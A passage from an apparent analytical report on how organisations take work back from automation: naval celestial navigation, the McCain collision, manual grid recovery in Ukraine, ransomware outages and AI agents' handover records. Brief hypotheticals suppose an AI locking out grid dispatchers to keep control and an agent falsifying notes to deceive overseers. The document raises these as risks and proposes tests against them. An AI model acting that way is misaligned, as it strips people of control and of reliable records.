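Press reports in 2015 mostly attributed the return to the threat of cyberattack. In the academy's own announcement, *Charting a New Course*, Arneson (2015) mentioned jamming and cyberattack but said the electronics were more likely to fail for ordinary reasons, such as worn equipment, electrical faults or a broken satellite. The head of the Navy had ordered the change, and the Navy added the subject to its list of core skills for officers so that it would be harder to drop again.

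### The academy that had never stopped

The US Merchant Marine Academy at Kings Point, New York, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. One of its instructors, Captain Timothy Tisch, shared materials to help Annapolis rebuild its lessons. Annapolis used its own officers to teach them.

Kings Point also had GPS receivers, but its students still had to learn celestial navigation. To qualify as a third mate, they must pass a Coast Guard exam that places heavy emphasis on the subject, according to Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine. The Coast Guard's own academy nevertheless dropped it from 2005 to 2008, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

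Enthusiasm alone had not preserved the skill. In the early 1980s a retired Navy captain, Terry Carraway, founded the Navigation Foundation to keep people proficient in it. The foundation had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002. Carraway, by then 88, told the Los Angeles Times that the old navigators had all died. Kings Point, by contrast, had to train new navigators every year because of its exam.

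In 2016 the destroyer USS Benfold took four Kings Point students on a patrol. In *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*, its captain, Justin Harts, admits that he had talked confidently about celestial navigation but was too rusty to teach it. He asked the students to work with his quartermasters and take the ship from Japan to Guam without GPS. Their only modern aids were a watch and a pocket calculator. Their first night's position was within five nautical miles of the GPS reading, and over 1,341 miles the ship was never more than four miles off its track.

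The Navy could probably have restored its lessons without Kings Point, though more slowly. The standard textbook was still in print, Annapolis had kept its sextants, and the Navy had been training ships' navigators again since 2011. Many officers who had taken the full course before 1998 must still have been serving. Because the gap was short, the Navy mostly needed to refresh knowledge it still had. A second institution like Kings Point would matter far more after fifty years, but by then it might have dropped the subject too, for the same reasons as the first. If every city handed its payroll to AI, it would take an outside requirement like the Coast Guard's exam to keep a few people preparing payslips by hand.

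### Three hours in a classroom

Annapolis students got three hours on the theory of celestial navigation, with slides, homework and tests, inside a broader navigation course. They did not learn to use a sextant, a spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator. Headlines about the return of the sextant therefore exaggerated what Annapolis had restored. The Navy's Surface Warfare School in Newport, Rhode Island, gave commissioned officers 26 hours of celestial navigation, including sextant practice.

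Classroom hours are a poor measure of what crews can do at sea. In 2020 the captain of the minesweeper USS Patriot said that quartermasters and navigators learned celestial navigation briefly in school and rarely practised it afterwards (Fairbanks, 2020, *Celestial Navigation on USS Patriot (MCM 7)*). His crew had just sailed 1,100 miles by the stars, using a computer for the calculations.

Since 2015, Navy regulations have required every ship to complete a set of celestial observations and calculations daily. Walter O'Donnell, who runs the Newport course for ships' navigators, asked more than 1,000 students whether they had ever done one. Fewer than half had, according to *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025), and most admitted that it was the first thing they gave up when administrative work piled up. The count was informal, and some students may not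 yet have held a job that included the exercise, but it suggests that the daily requirement was a poor guide to how many people had practised.

### Five days on USS Essex

In February 2022 the amphibious assault ship USS Essex sailed from Hawaii to San Diego without electronic navigation on its bridge. Caroline Stanton Chlaupek was the ship's navigator, and O'Donnell came aboard to help. They also did without STELLA, the Navy's celestial navigation software, and worked out every position by hand.

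The ship ended the first day five nautical miles off its track, then stayed within two. By the time it reached San Diego, after more than 1,800 nautical miles, the crew's plotted positions were consistently within one.

The crew found waiting harder than the calculations. A sextant needs a visible horizon as well as stars, so the ship routinely went 12 hours overnight without a fix, and clouds twice stretched this to more than 15. A navigator who corrects the course at dusk learns at dawn whether the correction worked. At 16 knots, a heading that is wrong by one degree puts the ship

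16 × 12 × tan 1° ≈ 3.4 nautical miles

off its track by morning. O'Donnell and Chlaupek therefore made only small corrections. They add that watch officers, freed from the screen, stopped fiddling with the course to stay exactly on an electronic line, which saved fuel.

Star navigation is a good example of degraded operation because a ship in mid-ocean has nothing nearby to hit, so it can tolerate not knowing its exact position. The Essex could go half a day that way, whereas the pilots of flight 447 had less than a minute before the stall warning became continuous.

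The voyage was also close to a best case. Chlaupek had trained the bridge crew before the deployment and made them practise on two earlier ocean crossings, checking their work against GPS. An expert instructor was on board. Sailors elsewhere in the ship still had GPS and would warn Chlaupek if the Essex strayed more than 10 nautical miles. Even then, she and O'Donnell spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, including three to four hours of hand calculations. A wartime navigator with other duties and no instructor could not easily keep that up.

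STELLA would do most of the arithmetic and doesn't need satellites, so a crew whose GPS is jammed but whose computers work has a much easier job than one that has lost all its electronics. O'Donnell and Chlaupek say any graduate of the navigator course can navigate by the stars with STELLA. Few ships have tried to do it without electronics. The destroyer USS Porter made a similar Atlantic crossing in June 2023, after its navigator and senior quartermaster had expressed interest, so both successes come from ships with unusually keen navigators.

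The Navy has since expanded its training. The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*, published in summer 2026, says that Newport lengthened its navigator course from five weeks in 2025 to seven. The commander of the surface fleet has also ordered ships to practise celestial navigation whenever they cross open ocean. The Navy credits the longer course with a 17% rise in pass rates among enlisted students, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how well they navigate a year later. Given what happened to the daily exercise, the Navy will also need to check that ships follow the order. O'Donnell and Chlaupek suggest an easy check: the navigator hands the captain the previous day's worksheet with the noon report.

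Practice may also help while the electronics are working. O'Donnell told the Department of War that students who start with paper methods can later notice when something is wrong on the ship's electronic chart. That is plausible, since a navigator with an independent estimate can compare it with the screen, but the Department of War gives no test results for it.

### What the stars cannot replace

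A star fix can replace the position a ship gets from GPS, but not the very precise time that GPS satellites also broadcast. Navy regulations cover both, requiring ships to prepare for the loss of "position, navigation, and timing". Military radios and data links commonly use satellite time to stay synchronised, and many weapons use satellite signals to find their targets. A sextant can't do either job, since using one already requires an accurate clock and a position accurate to a mile is too imprecise for aiming a missile. Ships can carry their own precise clocks, but these are a separate backup that must be bought and maintained. Without GPS, a crew could therefore navigate across the Pacific by the stars but still be unable to fight as it had trained to.

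Paper charts have become harder to get while the Navy has been restoring celestial navigation. According to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, the US ocean agency NOAA stopped distributing paper charts in December 2024, and every commissioned Navy ship now relies on electronic ones. The mostly blank plotting sheets that the Essex used in mid-ocean are a different product. The loss of paper charts matters more near land, where a crew without electronics has to take bearings on lighthouses and headlands and plot them on a detailed chart.

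It is also unclear what reliance on GPS does to people who still have it. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a $200,000 US defence-funded study at the University of Texas at Arlington. Over a year, the psychologists Steven Weisberg and Hunter Ball plan to compare what people notice and remember in virtual reality with and without navigation aids. They hope to learn which designs leave people able to think for themselves, and whether some people come to depend on the aids more than others. They had no results when the study was announced in June 2026. This comparison can show whether an aid distracts people while they use it. To find out how ten years of GPS affects a soldier's map reading, researchers would have to follow soldiers for much longer, or at least compare soldiers with different histories of GPS use.

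### Putting the levers back

The Navy has also made equipment simpler, so that sailors need less skill to take control. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, killing ten sailors and injuring 48.

According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain saw at 5:19 a.m. that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the engines at the same time, and ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles. Using touch screens, the crew accidentally transferred the steering as well, and unlinked the two propellers' throttles. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, but it was working from another console. When the second sailor tried to slow the ship, only one propeller slowed, which turned the destroyer faster into the tanker's path.

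The crew had been running the system in a backup manual mode. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, a summary by the US transport accident investigator, this mode removed a safeguard against transferring the steering by mistake. The NTSB blamed poor training and oversight, but also concluded that the design of the touch screens had made the errors more likely. A sailor with a hand on two levers can feel that one is further forward than the other, but the second sailor did not notice the difference on the screen.

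The Navy surveyed the fleet rather than keeping the touchscreens and giving everyone more training. Sailors overwhelmingly asked for physical throttles. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding, conceded that the Navy had made the controls "just overly complex", according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). No Navy specification had covered bridge design, so shipbuilders largely decided it, and they wanted to include new technology.

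The new levers work alongside the touch screens, and sailors can lock the levers together so that both propellers get the same order. Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers* quotes a Navy spokeswoman as saying that anyone on the bridge would see a mismatch immediately. This visibility also helps an officer who has to take over after months without touching the controls.

The Navy planned to fit the first set of throttle levers in summer 2020, but progress across the fleet was slow. In May 2023, sailors from USS Fitzgerald were training on the levers in a Philadelphia laboratory because their ship did not have them yet, according to DVIDS's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*.

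Levers would probably have helped the McCain's crew notice that only one propeller had slowed. But the accident started with the mistaken transfer of steering to another console, which the helmsman could not have seen from the levers. The crew needed a clear display of which console was in control and enough training to look for it.

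## Power grids and factories run by hand after cyberattacks

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Workers restored it by hand the same day. The companies had no warning, whereas the crew of USS Essex chose when to switch off their electronics and practised first.

These companies carry electricity from the high-voltage network to homes and businesses. Their dispatchers normally use control-room screens to open and close circuit breakers, the large switches in substations. The attackers had obtained passwords and used the same controls. Dispatchers watched the cursors move but could not stop them, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems. The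 alert puts the number of affected substations at more than 50. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by a security training organisation and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, counts at least 27 but says the true number is probably higher.

The attackers also tried to stop the companies from recovering. They wiped computers, flooded phone lines with calls and damaged the devices that relay commands from the control room to the substations so badly that even the manufacturer could not repair them. According to *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016), the companies could restore power only by taking their control systems offline and working manually. Crews went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers themselves. SANS reported that this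 took three to six hours. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, 80,000 customers lost power starting at about 3:30 p.m., and all of them were reconnected by 6:56 p.m.

### Why it worked in Ukraine

The crews had equipment that a person could operate on site. According to SANS, a power grid also keeps supplying electricity until something changes its state, so utilities often lose their control systems without losing power. The crews therefore had to put each breaker back in position but did not have to keep adjusting it, unlike a pilot, who has to keep flying an aircraft.

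ICS-CERT found that the companies had no plan for an attack like this but recovered quickly because they had experience running their networks by hand. The US nuclear weapons agency, by contrast, had a plan for relearning how to make Fogbank but few people who had ever made it.

The number of substations was manageable too. In an invented example, if 20 crews each need 90 minutes to reach and restore a substation, they can restore 50 substations in three rounds, or four and a half hours. Equally skilled crews would need 25 rounds, or more than 37 hours, to restore 500.

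The companies were also lucky with the weather. Sobczak and Behr (2016) report in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that temperatures that day reached the 50s Fahrenheit (above 10°C) across large parts of the country. Kyiv's December average is below freezing. People in the affected areas were also used to power cuts, and hospitals kept backup generators. These conditions made a six-hour outage tolerable. The same outage might not have been tolerable at −15°C in a city full of electrically heated flats.

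Operations did not return to normal when the power came back. In an update on 7 March 2016, almost 11 weeks after the attack, ICS-CERT described all three companies as still running under constraints. Sobczak and Behr write that the worst-hit companies spent "months" in manual mode because they could not trust their networks.

Manual operation over a period like that requires a lot of staff. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock takes 50 × 168 = 8,400 hours a week, or 210 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. The Ukrainian companies may not have needed nearly this many, but a utility that has cut its field staff to a few dozen could restore its substations in a day and still be unable to keep people there all winter.

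ICS-CERT advised utilities to write plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. This is good advice for anyone handing a grid to AI, because most backup plans assume the automation has merely stopped. A very capable AI system trying to keep control could lock out the dispatchers, change passwords and disable equipment, as the Ukrainian attackers did. People would then need a way to work the breakers that bypassed everything the AI controlled.

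### Whether a more automated grid would recover more slowly

American officials thought a recovery like Ukraine's might be harder in the United States. ICS-CERT noted that US infrastructure generally relies more on automation than Ukraine's. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report on a bill of that name, said the attack could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on manual technology more than most American utilities do. SANS thought that more automated utilities might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

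This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing similar attacks on grids with different amounts of automation. The Ukrainian companies had automated enough for someone to open breakers remotely at many substations, which SANS and E-ISAC think made them attractive to the attackers. They had also kept staff who could work without remote control. A second attack, in December 2016, cut power from a substation belonging to Ukrenergo, the national transmission operator. Slowik (2018), in *CRASHOVERRIDE*, says that Ukrenergo switched to manual mode and began restoring power within 30 minutes. That quick response is encouraging for manual operation, but restoring one substation is a much smaller job than restoring dozens.

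American utilities have large repair crews and send them to help one another after storms, which could make up for some lost practice. But a crew from another state can replace a fallen pole more easily than restore an unfamiliar control system. According to a report quoted by FCW (2016), a magazine about government technology, restoring these systems after a cyberattack takes training specific to each utility.

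In June 2016, a group of senators proposed that the government study simpler backups for the power grid. According to Utility Dive, they wanted to isolate the most important parts of the grid using "retro" technology, such as analogue controls and manual procedures. An attacker cannot operate a purely manual switch over the internet. The 2019 version of the bill authorised $10 million for a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. Congress included the programme in a defence act that December.

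The Department of Energy then formed a task force. The department's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* describes the group's work as mostly related to the supply chain for control equipment, including evaluating standards and identifying new kinds of vulnerability. This work can help prevent intrusions, but a utility also has to know how to run its network after one occurs.

In Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States*, Culler, Lampe and colleagues (2025) suggest that states ask applicants for energy grants how long their critical functions can run without automation. In one example, a small local grid must supply a hospital for seven days even if its automation fails, and the applicant has to explain how staff would run it by hand. A project gets full marks for engineered controls only if every critical function has a manual override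 or a fail-safe.

These are the right questions, but states can choose whether to ask them, and one sample scoring scheme gives the whole subject 5% of the marks. An applicant can also write a convincing description of manual operation even if none of its staff have tried it. A one-day drill with the automation off would be better evidence.

### Norsk Hydro

Manual work went less evenly at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. On 19 March 2019 it discovered that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had spread through its computers. The company refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups. Meanwhile, staff worked with pen and paper, and some plants brought back retired workers who remembered how to run production the old way.

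In a public update a week after the attack, Norsk Hydro described production in each business area.

| Business area | Production on 26 March 2019 |
|---|---|
| Energy | Normal |
| Bauxite and alumina | Normal |
| Primary metal | About normal, with more manual work |
| Rolled products | About normal |
| Extruded products, three of four units | 70–80% of normal |
| Extruded products, building systems unit | Almost at a standstill |

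The difference probably has more to do with information than with skill. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its operators can keep working for a while without seeing new orders. The building systems unit supplies many different parts for windows, doors and façades. Its staff had to know which parts each customer had ordered, which a retired machine operator could not have told them.

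Norsk Hydro estimated that the attack cost it 300–350 million kroner in the first week and 550–650 million (up to about $75 million) in the first half of 2019. Most of this was lost sales and margins in extruded products. Slightly more than half the estimated loss came in the first week, which suggests that production recovered fairly quickly. Office work took longer to recover, and the company postponed its first-quarter results from the end of April to June.

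The company made these estimates itself, and it had an interest in showing customers and investors that it was coping. It also did not measure how much the retirees contributed. They may have been essential at a few plants and made little difference elsewhere.

### Ireland's health service

Manual work did much more harm in hospitals. On 14 May 2021, ransomware struck the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health system. The HSE shut down all its computer systems to stop the attack from spreading, and hospitals switched to paper. The HSE reported that appointments fell by as much as 80% in some areas. The shutdown also interrupted radiotherapy for about 500 cancer patients.

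Doctors and nurses still knew how to treat patients, but they could not easily look up a patient's history or compare a new scan with an old one. Laboratory staff had to pass on results by phone or on paper, which took longer and added a chance of copying a number wrongly or attaching it to the wrong patient. Hospitals therefore concentrated on urgent cases and postponed others.

Radiotherapy had no real manual version, because the machine has to deliver a calculated dose to a precise place, following a plan stored on a computer. Even experienced staff can't safely aim the beam from memory. The HSE had to restore its own equipment or find other hospitals that could treat its patients, and some went to private hospitals.

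The attackers handed over a decryption key without payment six days after the shutdown, but the HSE still had to clean and check each system before staff could rely on it. Restoring 1,075 of its 1,087 applications took until 21 September, more than four months after the attack, according to a review it commissioned from the consultancy PwC. An organisation that expected to work by hand only until somebody fixed the fault could easily have prepared for just a week of manual work.

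Nobody knows how much lasting harm the patients suffered. A delayed diagnosis may shorten a patient's life years later, and it would be hard to prove that the attack was responsible. The fall in appointments measures how much care the hospitals could not provide on time, but not how many people became sicker as a result.

### Why weeks by hand are weak evidence

The staff in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro were filling in while others rebuilt the systems, so neither case shows that people could take these functions back for good. The retirees at Norsk Hydro, for example, could come in for a few weeks without giving up their retirement.

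Backlogs also look harmless in a short outage. Suppose a team working by hand completes 80% of the work that arrives each week. After four weeks, it is 0.8 of a week behind and can catch up when the computers return, so a manager who saw only that month might reasonably call the fallback a success. After a year, the team is more than ten weeks behind and still falling further behind.

The records also go out of date. A plant can work from last week's printed orders for a few days, but by the next month it needs new orders, prices and delivery dates. Staff then have to collect and distribute this information themselves, in addition to their usual work. At Norsk Hydro, the problem soon affected the accounts and delayed the company's results.

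A short outage also tests only the current staff, so an organisation can get through a month of manual operation even if it has no way to pass on their skills. Ukraine's crews already knew how to run a substation, so nobody had to recruit or teach them during the emergency. If the companies had given up remote control permanently, they would have had to train replacements as those workers retired.

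Still, a month of manual work is far more useful than a set of written procedures. It shows an organisation which tasks people can do and where the work piles up, and it gives staff practice they would otherwise never get. To find out whether it could take back a function permanently, the organisation would have to run at least part of it by hand for a full year, including the busiest season and the annual accounts, with newly trained staff as well as veterans. The backlog would also have to stop growing.

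## When only the AI system knows the current state of the work

Norsk Hydro's retired machine operators had the skills but lacked the customers' current orders. An experienced airline crew flying over the Pacific in 1985 had trained for engine failures but lost control of their aircraft, partly because they did not know how much the autopilot was doing to keep it level.

### China Airlines flight 006

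On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, with 274 people on board. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the outermost engine on the right wing failed to speed up with the other three at about 10:11. A minute and a half later it stopped producing thrust. The left wing now had more thrust than the right, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right.

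A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it kept the wings almost level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left.

| Time | Control wheel, degrees to the left | Aircraft's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7 | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20 | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9 (the autopilot's limit) | About 3° left |
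| 10:13:58 | About 22.9 | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22 | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20 | 64° right |

For almost three minutes the aircraft flew nearly level and its heading changed by only about 4°. Apart from the falling airspeed, the control wheel was the only sign in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse. The captain did not normally look at the wheel when he scanned his instruments, and his hands were not on it.

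At 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot because he wanted to lower the nose faster and regain speed. Within four seconds the wheel returned to the centre, removing what was left of the correction. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain stabilised it at about 9,500 feet, after it came out of the clouds and he could see the horizon. Parts of the tail had broken off and two people were seriously injured, but the crew landed safely at San Francisco.

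During the fall the pilots thought their attitude indicators had failed, and the flight engineer thought the other three engines had stopped. NTSB investigators concluded that the engines had kept running and that the crew were probably disoriented and did not believe instruments that were working. The flight recorder shows that the wheel was turned to the right for several seconds, which made the roll worse.

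The captain had 15,494 flying hours and had dealt with engine failures on 11 simulator training flights. The procedure in his training manual was to correct with the rudder and disconnect the autopilot. He could probably have done this at 10:12, since crews had coped on two earlier flights when the same engine lost thrust. By 10:14:50 he needed to recover from an extreme bank in cloud, which the airline did not teach.

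The information was only partly hidden in this case. The investigators mainly blamed the captain for failing to watch his instruments, and listed his reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. He was staring at the airspeed indicator, and the attitude indicator right beside it had shown the aircraft rolling right for about 50 seconds before he took over. But he had little reason to check it while the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

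An AI agent could mask a problem in much the same way. Suppose an agent orders a hospital's dressings and the regular supplier starts delivering late. The agent makes up the shortfall from an expensive dealer, buying 5% of the hospital's dressings there in March and 60% by September. The shelves stay full, so the manager sees nothing wrong. If the hospital then drops the agent, its staff may know how to order dressings but not know that the regular supplier has nearly collapsed.

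### Getting back into the loop

Psychologists describe someone in the captain's position as "out of the loop". Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied how people recover from being out of the loop. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions using rules taken from human experts, and then made the system fail. They also measured situation awareness, which is how well people perceive and understand what is happening and anticipate what comes next.

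Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. People who had kept more control over the task while the automation was working lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people probably lost awareness because automation had shifted them from actively working things out to passively taking in information. This fits Bainbridge's observation that operators can write down numbers without noticing them.

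In slides for her company, SA Technologies, Endsley divides the problem into detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in. An organisation that decides to take a function back from AI doesn't have to detect a failure, because it chooses when to take over. It still has to work out the current state, which usually covers far more than one aircraft.

Giving people part of the task may help. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had 30 students play a game of eliminating coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. The researchers compared ten levels of automation, from none to full. In some ten-minute trials they returned control to the student three times without warning, for a minute each time. In others they froze the screen and asked the student what was going on.

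The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer only helped carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer developed strategies together, perhaps because this gave them too much to do. They let the most boxes through when they had no help.

This suggests that people should keep making the decisions and let AI do the routine work. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies have systematically tested how the degree of automation affects people, and that their results are somewhat mixed. When there are tens of thousands of decisions, making them is also much of the work that AI was meant to save.

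Kaber and Endsley also appear to cite flight 006 as an example, although they give the wrong airline and year and say the autopilot corrected with the rudder. The autopilot could not use the rudder, which is why it reached the limit of what it could correct.

A player who loses track of the boxes can see them all on the screen, but an office run by an AI system may have no display that shows people the current state of all the work.

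### Where AI agents keep the state of their work

Suppose a city uses AI agents to run its housing office. The agents check applications, ask landlords and employers for documents, arrange inspections and pay deposits. Information about the current state of this work is spread across several places, and the office can recover some of it much more easily than the rest.

| Where the state is | Can the office export it? | Can a person read it? | Can a person act on it? |
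|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only if the supplier agrees | No | No |
| Working context | Yes, if the software saves it | Usually, but it may be very long | Yes, while it is current |
| Memory stores | Usually | The notes, but not the numerical index | Yes, if the notes have dates and sources |
| Messages between agents | Yes, if the software logs them | Partly | Seldom without the rest of the exchange |
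| Half-finished actions | Only the office's side | Yes | After checking with the other party |
| Promises to outsiders | Only those in writing or on a recording | Yes | Yes, if someone finds them in time |

A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, normally stay the same while an agent works. They therefore contain nothing about this week's applications, though they do contain the agent's habits, such as which letters it accepts as proof of income. Caseworkers who take over will decide some borderline cases differently, so two neighbours in the same circumstances may get different answers in the same month.

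The working context is the text the model uses at a given step, including its instructions, the documents it has opened and the results of its recent actions. Its size is limited, so the software shortens or drops older material as a case goes on. An exported context may therefore contain an agent's two-line summary of a landlord's letter but not the letter itself. Many models also write out their reasoning, but that text is not a fully reliable record of why they acted.

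Agents keep longer-lasting notes in memory stores. The software often finds the right note by searching an index of numbers that represent each note's meaning. A caseworker can read a note such as "waiting for landlord", but also needs to know who wrote it, when, and whether the landlord has replied since. If the office exports 300,000 notes without the search software, the caseworker may struggle to find those about one family.

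Messages between agents can be hard for people to follow even in plain English. "Same as 4471, hold until inspection clears" is clear to an agent that has just handled case 4471, but a caseworker also has to open that case, which may refer to another.

Half-finished actions are more dangerous because someone else holds part of the record. Suppose an agent tells the bank to pay a $900 deposit and the office switches the system off before the bank replies. If a caseworker sends the payment again, the landlord may get $1,800, but if she doesn't, the family may lose the flat. The housing office's logs can't show whether the first payment went through, so she has to ask the bank.

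Restoring a backup can make this worse. If the last backup is from midnight and the office switches the agents off at 3 p.m., the restored records are missing fifteen hours of payments, letters and appointments that have already happened. A caseworker who trusts the backup will repeat some of them.

Promises are the easiest information to lose. An agent on the phone may have given an applicant until the 30th to send her payslips. If the system saved only "awaiting payslips", a caseworker who applies the usual 14-day limit will reject her application. The office may not learn of the promise until she appeals.

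### An office with 40,000 open cases

Even complete and readable records take time to read. In an example with invented numbers, the agents have 40,000 open cases when the city switches the agents off. The office has kept 60 experienced caseworkers who need no retraining. Each can spend 30 hours a week on cases, for a total of 1,800 hours a week.

If a caseworker needs 45 minutes to read one case and work out where it stands, all 40,000 take 30,000 hours, or about 17 weeks. But the office also receives 1,500 new cases a week, which take an hour each. This leaves only 300 hours a week for the old ones:

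30,000 / (1,800 − 1,500) = 100 weeks.

Caseworkers still have to finish each old case after reading it. If that takes another half an hour per case, the total rises to 50,000 hours and the office needs 167 weeks, or more than three years. If applications rose by 20%, to 1,800 a week, the caseworkers would have no time for the old cases.

But most cases can wait. Suppose 2,000 cases involve a deadline in the next two weeks, such as an eviction date. Reading and finishing these would take 2,500 hours. The staff could do this in time if they put off everything else, since they have 3,600 hours in two weeks.

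To deal with the urgent cases, people have to know which ones they are. If they picked cases at random and only read them, they would get through 4,800 in two weeks, or 12% of the total. They would expect to find about 240 of the 2,000 urgent cases and would not have finished any of them. With a reliable list of deadlines, the same people could deal with all 2,000.

An ordinary database with a deadline column would provide most of this list, but it would miss deadlines that agents had changed by phone or message without updating the column.

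### Code that AI writes faster than people can read it

Programmers face a similar reading problem with software that AI has written. In 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, described porting 535,496 lines of Bun's code in 11 days. Porting means rewriting a program to work in another language or on another kind of system.

That is an average of almost 49,000 lines a day. If we assume that a programmer can read and understand 400 lines an hour, reading the whole port once would take one person about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks. Keeping up with the work as it happened would have taken about 15 people reading full time.

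A port is easier to take over than new software, because people who know the old version already know what each part is for. Programmers also don't need to read all the code. They usually learn a program's general structure, study the part they have to change, and use automatic tests to catch mistakes elsewhere. But as Balepur and colleagues' students showed, people can watch an agent edit a program without understanding it.

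Finished code is also only part of the state of a programming project. A team that dismisses its agents halfway through needs to know which failures the agents were about to fix, which shortcuts were temporary, and which approaches they had tried and abandoned. Otherwise, the programmers may spend a week repeating an approach that already failed. These facts are often missing from the code, just as the reasons for the rules are often missing from old tax software.

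### Whether AI hands over work better than people do

People, too, are often bad at passing on the current state of their work. When AccComp's key user left, the firm lost most of its up-to-date knowledge of fixed assets. A caseworker who resigns may leave behind handwritten notes and promises made by phone that nobody else heard.

AI agents could keep much better records than people do. Their software can save every message and record every call. The office can then copy all of it to another computer and search 40,000 cases for the word "eviction" in seconds. An agent can also update a handover note in the same format after every step of every case, which few offices would pay people to do.

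If good notes cut the reading time in the housing office from 45 minutes to nine per case, the caseworkers could read all the old cases in 6,000 hours instead of 30,000, which would take 20 weeks instead of 100. With such notes, taking work back from AI might be easier than taking it over from a colleague who has left.

This depends on some ordinary preparation. The office must own the logs and be able to open them without the supplier's software. The agents must make their promises through channels the office records, and they must write the notes as they work, because the supplier may go bankrupt before anyone can ask for them.

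The notes also have to cover the right things. A note that lists the hospital's stock of dressings as normal would be accurate but nearly useless. The manager needs to know that the agent is buying 60% of the dressings from a dealer and will run out of money to do so in three weeks. The captain of flight 006 likewise needed to know how far the autopilot had turned the wheel and how close it was to its limit.

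The argument for AI handovers is weakest when an organisation withdraws authority because it suspects the AI of deceiving it, because that same AI wrote the notes and perhaps some of the logs. Staff would have to rely on records it could not alter, such as bank statements, incoming letters and the landlords' own copies. A different AI system could compare these with the notes overnight, so staff would need to read only the cases that didn't match. This would catch a false payment record, but it would miss a promise that only the applicant remembers.

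An office could test whether AI agents hand over work better than caseworkers do before it has to rely on the answer. For two months it would assign 200 new cases at random, half to agents and half to caseworkers. It would then give each case to a caseworker who had never seen it, with the existing notes and nobody to ask. The office would record how long these caseworkers took to choose the next step and check their choices by calling the applicant, the landlord and the bank. If they worked faster and missed fewer promises on the agents' cases, the agents would be better at handing over work, at least in that office.

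A test of this size could miss rare mistakes. If the 100 cases from the agents produced no serious error, the true rate could still be about 3%, because

(1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 0.05,

so an office with that error rate would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result. Among 40,000 cases, 3% is 1,200. To be similarly confident that the number is below 40, the office would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

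The test also assumes the agents are honest. To see what would happen if they weren't, the office could falsify 20 notes in a practice copy and count how many the caseworkers catch by checking the letters and bank statements. They might catch fewer when the notes are well written, since a clear, complete note gives them less reason to open the letters.

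## What the cases share and where they differ

The table covers the cases where people had to take work back, or tried to. It leaves out colonoscopy and programming, where researchers tested skills but no organisation had to give up AI permanently. Most of the entries for tolerable outage are rough estimates based on what happened.

| Case | What was missing | How people noticed | Time to rebuild | Tolerable outage | Who still had the knowledge |
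|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Practice at flying by hand at high altitude | The crash | Not measured | Under a minute | Probably specialist instructors |
| AccComp | How to record depreciation differences | Clients and the tax agency questioned the figures | At least a year | Months | The old program's vendor |
| Fogbank | Staff, a factory and the role of an impurity | Bad batches | About 8 years | Years | Nobody, in full |
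| Plutonium pits | A factory and its workforce | Production had stopped openly | 21 years from the 2014 law, if the new plant opens on time | Decades | Los Alamos and the archives |
| IRS tax file | Programmers who understood the code | Projects stalled as experts left | 17 years so far | Probably days or weeks | A few staff near retirement |
| Horizon | The Post Office's own means of running or replacing it | The Post Office tried to leave Fujitsu | At least 5 years so far | Probably days | Fujitsu |
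| Astute submarines | Designers, and officials able to judge their work | Delays came to light five years after signing | Several years | Years | An American submarine builder |
| Probation | Experienced officers | Inspections and missed targets | 5 years so far | Years, in a reduced form | The remaining officers |
| Star navigation | Lessons and regular practice | The Navy had dropped the lessons itself | A few years | About half a day in mid-ocean | The Merchant Marine Academy |
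| Ukraine's grid | Remote control | At once | 3 to 6 hours, by hand | Hours, in mild weather | The companies' own crews |
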